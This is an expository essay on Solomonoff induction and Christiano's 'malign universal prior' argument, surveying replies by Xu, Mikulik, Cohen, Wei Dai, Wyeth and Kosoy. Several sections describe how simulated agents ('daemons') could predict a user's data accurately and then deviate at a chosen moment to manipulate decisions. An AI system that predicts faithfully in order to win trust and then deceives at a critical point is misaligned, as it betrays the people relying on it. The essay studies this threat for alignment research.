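# Unlimited Computation in Solomonoff Induction: Does the Universal Prior Let Daemons Dominate?

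## What the universal prior measures: program length, not running time

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far and gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of how long they run. In 2016, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some short programs simulate whole universes whose inhabitants would choose the program's output to manipulate whoever relies on the prediction. The question is how much his argument depends on ignoring running time, and whether penalizing running time would defeat it.

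### Programs as hypotheses

The data come as a string of bits, such as the output of a camera. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can recast any problem of induction, such as predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven, as the problem of continuing such a string. A hypothesis is then a program that prints strings.

A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a few fixed rules and an unlimited memory tape. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can simulate any other, given a description of it. The version suited to prediction is the monotone machine, which Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes in detail. It reads its program bit by bit from left to right and writes output that it never erases. A program on such a machine can keep printing forever,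 much as a universe unfolds under fixed laws.

Now suppose that someone feeds the machine coin tosses instead of a program. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of L bits is 2^(−L). The universal prior, M, gives each string x the probability that the machine's output will begin with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

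"Minimal" means that removing any bits from the end of p would stop its output from beginning with x. This condition keeps the sum from counting the same program repeatedly with different padding. It also makes the programs in the sum a prefix-free set, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. A sequence of coin tosses can therefore begin with at most one of them, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

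The length of the shortest program that produces an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, K. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand nines in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the nines, while the shortest program for the random digits has to contain them all. The prior measures simplicity only by program length. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest programs tend to have most of the weight. Longer programs can still contribute, because weights add up. A million programs of equal length together have about as much weight as one program 20 bits shorter. Lang points out that a hypothesis can get a good deal of weight this way without having any short description.

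### A prediction from four programs

A toy case shows how prediction works. Imagine a machine on which only four programs print anything.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 bits | 000000… | 16/64 |
| 110 | 3 bits | 010101… | 8/64 |
| 11100 | 5 bits | 01011 01011… | 2/64 |
| 111010 | 6 bits | 0101 1111… | 1/64 |

The user, meaning whoever predicts or decides with the prior, has seen the bits 0101. The first program had the largest weight, but it is ruled out because it printed 0000. The other three fit, so M(0101) is 8/64 + 2/64 + 1/64 = 11/64. The probability of a given next bit is the weight of the fitting programs that print that bit next, divided by the weight of all the fitting programs. Only 110 prints a 0 next, so a 0 has probability 8/11, about 73 per cent, and a 1 has probability 3/11. If a 1 then appears, 110 is ruled out too, and the odds between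 the last two programs are two to one.

Solomonoff induction applies this procedure to all programs instead of four. Conditioning never changes the ratio between the weights of two programs that have matched every bit so far, so their relative weight still depends only on their lengths, whatever they compute internally.

### Dominance and the bound on losses

The case for the prior rests on a theorem about how little a user can lose by it. Call a source any computable rule that assigns probabilities to strings: a biased coin, a weather model, a program that prints one fixed sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M is equal, up to a constant factor, to a weighted mixture of all such sources, in which a source μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)). (The mixture also contains "semimeasures", sources that may stop printing at some point, but nothing below depends on them.) A sum of non-negative terms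 is at least as large as any one of its terms. For every string x and every computable source μ, therefore, and again up to that constant,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

This property is called dominance. For any source, the prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the source gives it.

The bound on losses follows in two lines. Log-loss is a standard score for forecasts in terms of probability: if a forecast gave probability q to the bit that then appears, the loss is −log₂(q) bits, so that a fifty-fifty forecast costs one bit and misplaced confidence costs many. Successive probabilities multiply along the string, and the total loss on x comes to −log₂ M(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

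−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The left side is the user's total loss. The first term on the right is the loss of a forecaster who knew the true source from the start. The user loses at most about K(μ) bits more than that forecaster, however long the string becomes. Rathmanner and Hutter give the same bound in natural logarithms, as K(μ) ln 2.

If program 110 is the true source in the toy case, the loss over the first four bits is −log₂(11/64), or about 2.54 bits. The fifth bit, a 0, adds log₂(11/8), or about 0.46 bits. The total is 3 bits, which is the length of the program. No competing program is left after that, so there is no further loss.

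Compared with a theory that takes a thousand bits to write down, the universal prior thus incurs at most roughly a thousand bits of excess loss in total, which is negligible on average over a stream of a billion bits. For a sequence without any randomness, the bound also limits the number of wrong guesses to not much more than K, because each wrong guess means that the true bit had a probability of one half or less, which adds at least one bit of loss. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite this as the standard result. Lang stresses that the guarantee requires only a computable source and holds even if an adversary picked that source to make prediction hard. The bound limits the total loss but not which bits the losses fall on, and this matters once agents control what some of the programs print.

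### Approximation and the choice of machine

Nobody can compute M(x) exactly, because that would require knowing whether each program will ever print x, and the undecidability of the halting problem rules out a general procedure for this. But one can approximate M(x) from below. Lang describes a method that runs all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time. Whenever a program's output begins with x, the method adds that program's weight to the estimate and skips its extensions. The estimate never decreases, and in the limit it reaches M(x). At no stage can one tell how far the estimate is below M(x), because a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x on the next step and add a large weight. Prediction is harder still, because it needs a ratio of two such estimates, which can rise or fall as both estimates increase.

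In this procedure, slow programs enter the estimate late, but they receive the same weight as fast programs of equal length. The limit of the procedure, M, does not depend on the order in which programs enter.

M also depends on the machine. If a translator of c bits lets machine U run programs written for machine V, every program for V has a counterpart on U that is c bits longer, so M on U is at least 2^(−c) times M on V. A translator in the other direction gives the corresponding bound in reverse. Changing the reference machine therefore shifts weights by at most a constant factor and total losses by at most a constant number of bits, whatever the data. Proponents of the prior find this reassuring, and for long strings they are right.

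The constant can still be large. A 100-bit translator allows a factor of 2^100, about 10^30. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string there is some universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They exclude such machines by assuming a "natural" one, with short translators to and from other natural machines, but admit that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists. Leike and Hutter add that if a machine's shortest program for the data is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m mistakes. They also prove that the long-run guarantee fails for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior. A forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but AIXI learns only about the actions it takes, so an unlucky choice of machine can leave it with a bias that no experience corrects.

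This matters for Christiano's argument, which compares the lengths of two programs that both fit the data. If one program is 30 bits shorter, it gets about a billion times more weight, but changing the universal machine could close or reverse that gap.

### Short programs that run for a very long time

How far apart length and running time can lie is easiest to see in a small invented language. It has 16 symbols, so each symbol takes 4 bits: the ten digits, a sign for powers, and five instructions (loop, wait, print 0, print 1, return to the start). One program in it reads:

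`loop 9^9^9 wait print0 print1 return`

The program is ten symbols long, or 40 bits. The machine waits 9^(9^9) steps, prints 01, then returns to the start and waits again. The number of steps has about 370 million digits, while the age of the universe, in the smallest units of time that physicists use, has 61 digits. The machine needs about 1.2 billion bits of memory just to count the steps.

With ones in place of the three nines, the program waits only one step before each pair of bits, but it is still 40 bits long and still prints 010101…. Both versions have a weight of 2^(−40), roughly one in a trillion, and because their output is identical, no amount of data can change their relative weight. A delay lowers a program's weight only through the bits needed to specify it. A fourth nine with its power sign adds 8 bits, which divides the weight by 256, but it makes the number of steps in the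 wait too large to write out in digits, even with all the matter in the observable universe. Memory use doesn't affect the weight either, except through program length.

The prior ignores running time because Solomonoff wanted it to rule out no computable explanation and to prefer simple ones, and a simple explanation can require an immense amount of computation. Fundamental physics seems to be an example. Its known laws fit on a few pages, but a program that applied them to every particle from an early state of the universe onwards would need more steps than any conceivable computer could perform. Rathmanner and Hutter consider every known physical system computable, though quantum mechanics requires a supply of random bits. To predict a camera's output, the program must also specify where the camera is in that universe and when it starts, as Lang notes for observers in general. The intended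 model, which is the program that produces the data in the way the user has in mind, consists of the laws plus this location and start time, so it is short but extremely slow.

A computational penalty, which lowers a program's weight for the time or memory it uses, would count against this model merely because the universe is large and old, and neither fact is evidence that the laws are wrong. The penalty would also weaken the bound on losses. A prior that lowers a program's weight as its running time grows (a speed prior) is no longer guaranteed to give the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each computable source gives it.

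The universal prior does not penalize running time, either for programs that simulate physics or for any others of comparable length. A program can also use its steps for more than counting. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Such a world takes very few bits to specify and can still produce rich outcomes. If living things arise in it after 10^100 steps, the long running time does not reduce the program's weight.

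### The word "daemon"

The term "daemon", used for the programs that worry Christiano, comes from a different setting. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article from Eliezer Yudkowsky's series on AI alignment, begins with natural selection. Selection optimised DNA so heavily that in one case the DNA came to specify brains, which pursued aims of their own that no longer matched the spread of genes. The article proposes that when heavy optimisation turns a system into an optimiser, "we could term the crystallized optimizer a 'daemon' of the previous system." Humans are daemons of natural selection in this sense. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the article to "probably" 2016 and traces a similar idea to a message that Wei Dai posted on the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003.

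Arbital also lists conditions that would rule out daemons. One is a solution space too restricted to contain general programs. The universal prior is at the opposite extreme because it gives weight to every program.

Jessica Taylor (2017), in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, brought the word "daemon" closer to its present use. In her example, an agent wants a rocket that will reach Neptune. It can design the rocket itself, or simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may well supply a working rocket carrying robots that serve the aliens' values. In her toy model, the aliens can influence the agent this way only because they can observe a logical fact that the agent cannot. An agent that could also observe it would ignore their message and pick the best rocket for itself.

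In Solomonoff induction, a daemon is a program containing agents who choose its output to influence the user. Optimisation pressure, which was central to the Arbital article, matters little here. No search has to create the daemon, because the sum includes every program from the start and conditioning only removes those that don't fit the data.

In *Open question* (2018), Christiano writes that he is "pretty convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction", and his intuition is that the problem comes from "too much compute". He suspects that daemons would not be a problem if one selected for computational efficiency alone, because a daemon uses computation to decide whether to predict well, and a smaller circuit could skip that step and simply predict. He labels the post "very informal" and offers no proof.

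## How agents inside a short program could control its predictions

Christiano set out his argument in a blog post on 30 November 2016. He later said that most readers could not follow it. LessWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 on variations of the argument, including a clarification by Vlad Mikulik (2018) and an essay by Mark Xu (2020), the source of the Game of Life example. These restatements argue in prose, and Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, complained in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025) that the argument came without a mathematical proof.

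### Six premises

The argument needs all of the following:

1. Some universes with simple physics take very few bits to specify.
2. In some of these universes, life appears and spreads until it controls much of what happens.
3. Some of the inhabitants work out that a short program would produce their universe.
4. Some of those inhabitants want to influence users of the universal prior in other universes.
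5. They can control an output channel, which is the rule by which a program reads bits out of the universe it simulates.
6. The whole program, including the bits that single out one user's data, is no longer than the intended model.

If all six hold, the universal prior gives at least as much weight to some daemon that fits the user's data as to the intended model.

Simple physics does seem to take little code to specify. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can run a universe rich enough for life. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu estimates the program length for the Game of Life. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented its rules in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu starts with 6 bytes, adds 8 for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals, and gets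 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The figure for the starting pattern is the least supported. Ten live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and in a variant of the game twelve are enough for one that copies itself, but Xu has no evidence that a pattern of this size would lead to intelligent life. He gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the total.

Xu expects evolution to occur in many universes because it is a simple mathematical regularity. He expects evolved agents to expand because resources help with almost any goal.

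Christiano thinks humans may well have a complete theory of physics, including the initial conditions of the universe, within the next billion years. A civilisation with such a theory could write its universe as a program in many formal languages and find the ones in which the program is short. A prior based on any of those languages gives this universe a large weight, so the civilisation's behaviour affects the predictions of anyone who uses that prior.

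Agents might want to control a prediction because doing so gives them some control over the decisions that depend on it. In Xu's example, a user asks the prior which program to write and run next. Agents in another universe could steer the answer towards programs that serve their values, or even towards a program that recreates them in the user's world. Christiano's argument does not require every civilisation to try this. If one in a thousand does, picking out such a civilisation takes about 10 bits, because 2^10 is roughly a thousand. Whether the attempt would be worthwhile for them is a separate dispute. In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024), nostalgebraist also doubted whether agents could understand a user's prior well enough to control it.

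Xu illustrates the output channel with a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Humans could make this program print whatever they liked by moving iron to or from the Moon. The rule takes many bits to state, so the program has little weight, and agents who wanted influence would look for shorter rules. In a cellular automaton that starts from a single live cell, one such rule is to read that cell repeatedly.

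A program that reads the cell from the first step prints a lot of output before any life appears, and the agents can't change that output. But a program can also start reading at some enormous step number that has a short description, or wait for a trigger, such as a brief pattern in one place that would almost never occur by chance. With a trigger, the agents could take as long as they liked before producing it. The intended model also has to specify when its camera starts, so both programs are longer, and only the difference in added length affects their relative weight.

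### Accurate first, wrong later

Once the agents have a channel, they would first predict the user's data accurately, because a single wrong bit would rule their program out. Then, at a moment that matters to them, they would print something else. In the four-program example, 110 and 11100 both printed 0101 before they diverged. A daemon would diverge from the intended model in the same way, except that the agents inside it would choose when.

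In that example the program with the odd fifth bit was also the longer one, but Xu argues that a daemon can predict well up to some point and then switch without containing any code that describes the switch. Its code describes physics and a channel. The agents who arise in that physics work out for themselves that predicting accurately and then deviating once, at the right time, serves their goals. The plan itself therefore adds nothing to the program's length, although the daemon still needs extra bits if only a few civilisations would adopt it.

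Xu uses an invented language, python^10, to illustrate how a detour can shorten a program. In python^10, the programmer has to type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to use Python's "exec" command, which runs quoted text as code, and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacked, its shortest programs would mostly bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program that produces a user's data may do so by simulating another universe, and whoever lives there can interfere with the output.

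### Counting the bits

Whether a daemon outweighs the intended model depends on four costs:

| Cost | Intended model | Daemon |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | The user's universe | The agents' universe |
| Output channel | The camera's location, start time and encoding | A rule whose output the agents can control |
| Motive | None | The share of civilisations that make the attempt |
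| Choice of target | None beyond the camera's location | One user's data among all the data the agents might aim at |

A commenter on Mikulik's post disputed the last row, objecting that an agent who wants to deceive a particular user has to know that user's data. The daemon would therefore need all the information in the intended model, plus whatever it takes to specify an agent. Christiano answered that the daemon only has to contain agents who choose at random among the strings they would like to influence. If one string in a quadrillion is important to influence, they save log₂(10^15), or about 50 bits.

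An illustrative calculation shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that the user's universe contains 2^200 places from which a program could read data, all equally hard to specify. The intended model then needs 200 bits to pick out the user's camera. If one place in a quadrillion supplies data for an important decision, there are about 2^150 important places. Agents who choose among these at random hit the user's camera with probability 2^(−150), which costs 150 bits. (The program can supply the randomness. In a universe with chance events, some of its bits determine how those events turn out, and the agents can use the events as dice.)

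Suppose also that the two universes have equally long descriptions and that the motive takes 10 bits to specify. The daemon is then shorter than the intended model if its channel takes fewer than 40 bits. With a 25-bit channel, the daemon takes 185 bits to the intended model's 200 and has about 33,000 times its weight. With a 60-bit channel, the daemon takes 220 bits and has about a millionth of the intended model's weight. Every figure except the 50 bits is made up, and a modest change in one of them reverses the result.

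The agents can make this saving because the universal prior does not weight data by importance. It does not favor data from a laboratory over data from inside a star. As Christiano remarks, a camera that a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth.

Christiano's original post reaches the same point through probabilities. Let q be the distribution of all the strings that people anywhere feed into the universal prior when something important depends on the result. Suppose that the agents manage to print strings in the proportions given by q, and compare them with any rival part of the prior that gives strings the probabilities r. After the data x, the agents' lead in bits is

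(initial lead) + log₂ q(x) − log₂ r(x)

The difference between the two logarithms is never negative when averaged over strings drawn from q, because no forecast of those strings does better on average than q itself. The agents' share therefore tends to grow with more data, until they deviate from q on purpose. Christiano guesses that their initial share is more than one in a million or one in a billion, which corresponds to a penalty of 20 to 30 bits. He calls that share absurdly high for a hypothesis about data as intricate as a camera's output.

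The agents can narrow their choice further by considering which users of the prior they could influence. A civilisation whose universe has a short description in one programming language gets little weight in predictions made with a very different language, so it can ignore the users of that language. Xu guesses that this leaves between one in a million and one in a billion universes to consider, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Together these guesses narrow the choice by 30 to 40 bits. A program without agents could in principle search for the same users, but it would need a description of their language written in that language. Christiano expects such a description to be much longer than those of the simplest universes, whereas the agents can infer the language from the fact that their own universe is simple in it.

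Xu also estimates that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, while a universe with agents in it takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. This ratio does little to favor daemons, because a daemon has to account for the same megabyte, and a 30-bit advantage is as decisive between long programs as between short ones.

The daemons need only a small lead in weight to control the predictions almost completely. A lead of 10 bits would give them a combined weight about a thousand times that of the intended model, or 99.9 per cent of the total. Christiano notes that if they then tried to control the predictions in only half of all cases, they would still have 99.8 per cent.

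### Whether the agents can reach the output

Roughly five years after Christiano's original post, Michael Cohen published a detailed reply denying that the agents could control a channel at all. He pictured a Turing machine with several work tapes, on which the simulated universe unfolds, and an output tape that the machine can write to but never read. The contents of the output tape therefore have no effect on the work tapes. Because the agents live on the work tapes, they could not learn what the machine prints from anything they observe.

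In Cohen's small example, a machine with two work tapes, an input tape, two symbols and ten internal states can be in 80 situations (2 × 2 × 2 × 10). In each one it might write a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The agents may understand their physics completely and still know nothing about which rule applies, because for every rule that prints a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple one that prints a 0. If they put a signal at some conspicuous spot, they are guessing blindly, and their intelligence doesn't improve the odds.

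Christiano agreed that the agents could not know the output rule, but argued that they did not need to. The same physics occurs in many programs that differ only in their output rules, and the agents can act on all of them at once. They could write the message into the most energetic events in their universe, into star-sized clumps of matter and into a vast number of ordinary cameras. Most output rules would still print useless data, and those programs would be eliminated when the user conditioned on real data. A daemon only needs the message to be picked up by some rules of reasonable weight.

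He answered the point about 0s and 1s with an example. Suppose the user has seen a string x and the agents want the next bit to be 1. They send out x followed by 1 as a series of photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A rule that swaps the two frequencies prints x with every bit flipped, so its output fails to match the data from the first bit and is never x followed by 0. A wrong guess about the encoding loses the agents some weight, but it does not make them promote the wrong prediction. The intended model loses weight in the same way, because it also has to specify which signal counts as a 1.

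The comparison with the camera is the stronger part of Christiano's reply. The people who built the user's camera also knew nothing about output rules, and they weren't trying to make its data easy to read. If physics were the Game of Life, a file on a hard drive would be a pattern of patterns, spread over many cells and moving through the grid, and a rule that extracted it would be very long. Agents who understood the grid could put the same bits into successive states of a single cell, which a short rule could read. Christiano admits that the camera has one advantage, because it comes earlier in history, when the world has fewer interesting things to search through, but he thinks the effect is tiny.

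Cohen gave some ground. He accepted that agents who write a particular thousand-bit string somewhere in their world make it slightly more likely that the string appears in the output, so they are not entirely ignorant. He still thought their control would be extremely imprecise. His case then shifted to a rival program, one that contains no scheming agents and simply picks out strings that matter to decision-makers. It would make the same saving of 50 bits or so and would never deviate. For this comparison he wrote down his guesses, with the range in which he thought his estimate might fall after another hour of work:

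| Item | Cohen's guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has printed nothing yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess a controllable output rule correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important strings | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate at the right moment | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Rival program without agents** | **30** | **18–100** |

The daemon's items add up to 96 bits, 66 more than the honest program's. On these guesses the honest program would have about 10^20 times as much weight, and daemons would hardly matter. Christiano replied that if a program can scan universes for important decision-makers, a similar program can scan for signals that agents built in order to be found. This second program would avoid many of the bits in the first three rows. Cohen agreed that it would save a good deal, and lowered his guess for the output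 rule from 40 bits to 25. He tentatively thought the two kinds of scan differ in length by 8 to 15 bits, while Christiano thought it extremely likely that the scan for signals was simpler.

Cohen's argument from the agents' ignorance does not show that control is impossible, because agents who cannot know the rule can still cover many rules at once. The remaining disagreement is about program lengths, which neither side calculated.

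### Predictoria and Adversaria

In January 2025, Wyeth's *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* named the two universes Predictoria, where someone uses the universal prior, and Adversaria, whose inhabitants want to influence the result. He pointed out that Adversaria matters to the user only as an explanation of the user's own observations. Taking it seriously means suspecting that one lives in a simulation run by Adversaria. This seemed to him "a pure complexity penalty", since it added a second universe to a physics that already explained everything.

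Wei Dai disputed this in a comment. He asked readers to assume that both universes have the same laws, P, and differ only in how they start. Adversaria has colonised its universe and runs a trillion copies of Predictoria, each a full physical reconstruction with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. Write K(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that produces a when b is given. The two descriptions of the user's data then have these lengths:

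Real Predictoria: K(P) + K(Predictoria's start | P) + K(pointer to the planet | …)

Simulated copy: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | …)

The laws appear in both sums and cancel. Adversaria's technology and plans appear in neither, because they follow from running P forward. Each sum then has only a starting state and a pointer left, and Dai sees no reason why these should be much longer for the copy. If each copy has about as much weight as the original, a trillion copies together outweigh it by 40 bits. Dai also has to assume that civilisations like Predictoria fairly often turn into civilisations like Adversaria, since otherwise the copies would be too rare to matter.

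This version avoids part of the dispute over output rules because the agents in Adversaria reconstruct the user's surroundings and don't have to guess how a program might read a message from them. A rule that locates the camera in Predictoria might also locate its copy in a reconstruction.

Three months later, after conversations at a conference with Sam Eisenstat and others, Wyeth published *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He now thought the argument depended on whether the laws of Adversaria are longer than a pointer to the user's planet in Predictoria. He had first rejected it because agents in Adversaria also have to find that planet, but he had overlooked that they care only about places where someone makes decisions, which already supplies most of the pointer. The universal prior does not presuppose that its data come from an inhabited planet, or that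 anyone is running a predictor there. Wyeth writes that it would be "surprised" to find itself inside a robot, so a hypothesis on which robots are the expected source of data has an advantage. Christiano describes the same advantage and puts it at 50 bits.

Wyeth has several reservations about the calculation. A full description of the daemon also needs a pointer to the moment when Adversaria interferes. He credits Abram Demski with the point that life in Adversaria probably has to evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Specifying intelligence directly would save the program time but remove its advantage, because a program that can describe intelligence can use the description to find the user in Predictoria without going through Adversaria. He also doesn't accept that a trillion copies multiply the weight by a trillion, presumably because more copies make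 the pointer to any one of them longer. He concludes that the argument's logic isn't obviously flawed, but that Adversaria doesn't beat the alternatives by much at the start and loses weight relative to them as observations without interference accumulate.

### Three meanings of "dominate"

People who say that daemons dominate the universal prior may mean that daemons have most of the weight on all strings, that they have most of it on the strings that important decisions depend on, or only that they distort some predictions. None of these is dominance in the sense of the theorem on losses.

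The argument gives no reason to believe that daemons have most of the weight on all strings, and none of these authors claims that they do. Agents have no motive to predict strings that nobody uses. Xu adds that no predictor can beat the universal prior across every possible distribution over strings, so agents who gain accuracy on the strings they care about lose accuracy on others.

Christiano wrote in 2016 that if people used the universal prior for a meaningful decision, the agents' part of it would be "probably the largest part, perhaps by far". Xu makes a somewhat weaker claim, that agents quite likely control a non-trivial fraction of the prior, conditional on an important decision and a particular version of the prior. He describes his argument as closer to an existence claim, for which one simple universe with interested inhabitants would be enough.

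Mikulik doubts that most strings can be affected this way but finds it very plausible that some can, and he considers any such influence worrying enough. He adds that Christiano's version of the argument, if correct, would make the agents' false continuation about as probable as the true one for a wide class of strings. Cohen denies that daemons make up most of the prior. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", though he no longer thinks the argument is formally wrong.

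For daemons to have most of the weight behind an important decision, their combined weight must exceed that of the intended model and all other honest programs together. Distorting a prediction takes much less. If the intended model is the only competitor, daemons that fall 7 bits short of it still shift a prediction by almost one percentage point, but if they fall 30 bits short, they have only about a billionth of the weight.

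## Which steps of the argument need unlimited computation

In his restatement of the argument, Mikulik says it is crucial that the universal prior lets a program run for as long as it needs before it prints anything. His example is a program that simulates Ackermann(Ackermann(10)) possible starting states of the world for Ackermann(Ackermann(10)) steps each. The Ackermann function takes a few lines of code to define but grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. In one common version, its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 61, and its value at 4 is so large that nobody could write out even the number of its digits. With that much computation, a program could search nearly every possible civilisation and pick the one easiest to influence.

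Mikulik admits that this computation is ridiculous, but nobody has to run it, because the universal prior is a mathematical object. The objection is that a daemon needs an enormous amount of computation to predict well, while its weight depends only on the length of its code. Mikulik finds it plausible that the effect would be far weaker, or absent, if the prior also weighted programs by speed.

A daemon needs computation for three purposes, and the machine that runs the program supplies it directly for only one of them:

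| Purpose | Source of the computation | Does the intended model need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running a universe until life arises and spreads | The machine | Yes, for the user's universe |
| Searching other universes for users worth influencing | The agents' own resources | No |
| Reproducing the user's past data | The agents' own resources | Yes, but the machine supplies it |

### Machine time and the agents' resources

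The machine has unlimited time and memory, but the agents inside a program can use only what their physics allows. In the Game of Life, for example, nothing spreads faster than one cell per step, so agents who start from one spot can have used at most on the order of t³ cell updates after t steps. If their universe eventually stops supporting computation, they can do only a finite amount in total, however long the machine keeps simulating it.

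A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimated how many programs our universe could check. If every atom could check one program in each smallest unit of time until the heat death, some 10^110 years from now, the total would be about 10^250 checks, enough to cover every program of up to roughly 800 bits once. The commenter wanted to show that nobody here could evaluate the universal prior by brute force, but the same limit would apply to agents in a universe like ours who wanted to search for victims.

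Xu estimated 128 bits for a Game of Life with intelligent inhabitants. Agents who divided 10^250 operations among all programs of that length could run each for about 10^211 steps, so a literal search of the very simplest universes is possible under these absurdly generous assumptions. At 1,000 bytes, the upper end of Xu's range, there are 2^8000 programs, too many for the agents to look at each even once. No civilisation in such a universe could come close to completing the search in Mikulik's example.

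Some universes allow more computation. In the Game of Life on an infinite grid, activity can continue forever and patterns can act as a general-purpose computer, so agents there could in principle carry out any computation given enough time. But an Ackermann-sized search would take them at least an Ackermann-sized number of steps, and a program that reads out their answer can't output it until they finish.

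### Running a universe

If computation were too scarce for any program to run a universe long enough for life to spread through it, this would remove daemons of Christiano's kind. It would probably also remove the intended model, which has to run the user's universe up to the moment the camera switches on.

The same difficulty came up in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. One commenter preferred a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a fixed length and a fixed running time. Another answered that such a cut-off would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because it is "insanely compute inefficient". The first commenter accepted this, replying that most of science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that need less computation, and that he only wanted a predictor that worked. On either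 view, the programs that remain are approximations. Limiting computation at this step therefore doesn't settle whether the daemon or the intended model prevails, because it excludes both.

A user may not need to run the other universe. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, made this point in a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. She imagines a powerful mind that wakes up in a strange world and wonders why it is itself rather than someone or something else. It works out which simple universes would produce intelligent life and what such life would want. Without simulating anyone, it concludes that it is probably living in a simulation. In Kosoy's view, the problem requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations, and enough intelligence to think about other universes in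 general terms. She therefore considers it a mistake to blame the problem on peculiarities of the universal prior.

Christiano also has reasoning in mind rather than simulation. In a comment on Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he wrote that nobody runs the relevant Turing machines. He was thinking of systems that base decisions on their best guesses about the prior, so the civilisation is "being imagined or reasoned about". If he and Kosoy are right, a shortage of computation would not by itself protect a user who reasons this way. But Kosoy's argument rests on an allegory, and she leaves the formal analysis for later.

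### Searching for users

The saving of about 50 bits in Christiano's argument comes from agents who aim only at important data, which requires them to know roughly what such data look like in other universes. Christiano described this work in the same exchange with Cohen, in a story told from the agents' side. Their civilisation simulates astronomical numbers of other civilisations and studies which models of computation they use to define their priors. It finds, say, that one in a million uses something equivalent to a Turing machine. It then devotes "a billion billion years of effort" to working out how to influence them.

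With enough computing power, the agents could run the universes they care about and randomly sample the important users in them. Christiano thinks this is most likely intractable. If so, the agents would have to estimate the distribution of users through a scientific project lasting billions of years. His version of the argument therefore doesn't depend on the exhaustive search that Mikulik describes.

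A rough estimate reduces the daemon's weight, as the made-up figures from the earlier calculation illustrate. The intended model took 200 bits and the daemon took 185, of which 150 picked out one user among 2^150 important ones. Suppose the agents can't identify important users so precisely and spread their efforts over a thousand times as many places. Picking out the user then takes 160 bits and the daemon takes 195 in total, so the daemon still has 32 times the intended model's weight. If they spread their efforts over a million times as many places, the daemon takes 205 bits and has a thirty-second of the intended model's weight. With no search at all, they would have to choose among all 2^200 places, and the daemon would fall behind by 35 bits.

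How much of the search the agents can carry out depends on their universe. Xu suggests that agents with a lot of computing power might find it relatively easy to predict what happens in simpler universes. He also describes a defence that would work only if the agents have little computing power. A user could make the choice of universal machine depend on very precise historical data, so that agents would have to simulate that history in detail to learn which version of the prior the user had chosen. Xu warns that this simulation might not be difficult in some universes.

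*Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* suggests that even agents with large resources might prefer to use them for something else, or might not understand a user with more computing power than they have.

### Matching the past data

A daemon must know where the important users are and must also reproduce everything the user has observed so far. A shortage of computation hurts the daemon most in the second task.

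Suppose the agents can compute only an approximate model of the user's world. They can still use chance events to sample definite bits from its forecasts, but they lose one bit of weight for every bit of log-loss beyond the intended model's. If their model loses a thousandth of a bit more than the intended model on each observation, a 15-bit lead is gone after 15,000 observations. Xu estimated the information behind an important decision at a megabyte or more, about 8 million bits. Over that much data, the daemon would lose 8,000 bits at the same rate. To keep any of its 15-bit lead, it would have to average less than about two millionths of a bit of excess loss per observation.

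The intended model has no such problem, because the machine runs the user's physics exactly. The time this takes doesn't affect the model's weight. The agents have to do the same calculation with computers built inside their own universe, so unlimited computation helps the intended model at this step.

How serious this is depends on the data. Xu expects the agents to have trouble if a user's predictions are very sensitive to precise historical details. Christiano has conceded that the hardest cases are those in which an exact historical simulation would predict much better than an approximate one and would require a great deal of computation. In such cases, he said, the universal prior could be benign once the user has conditioned it on real data.

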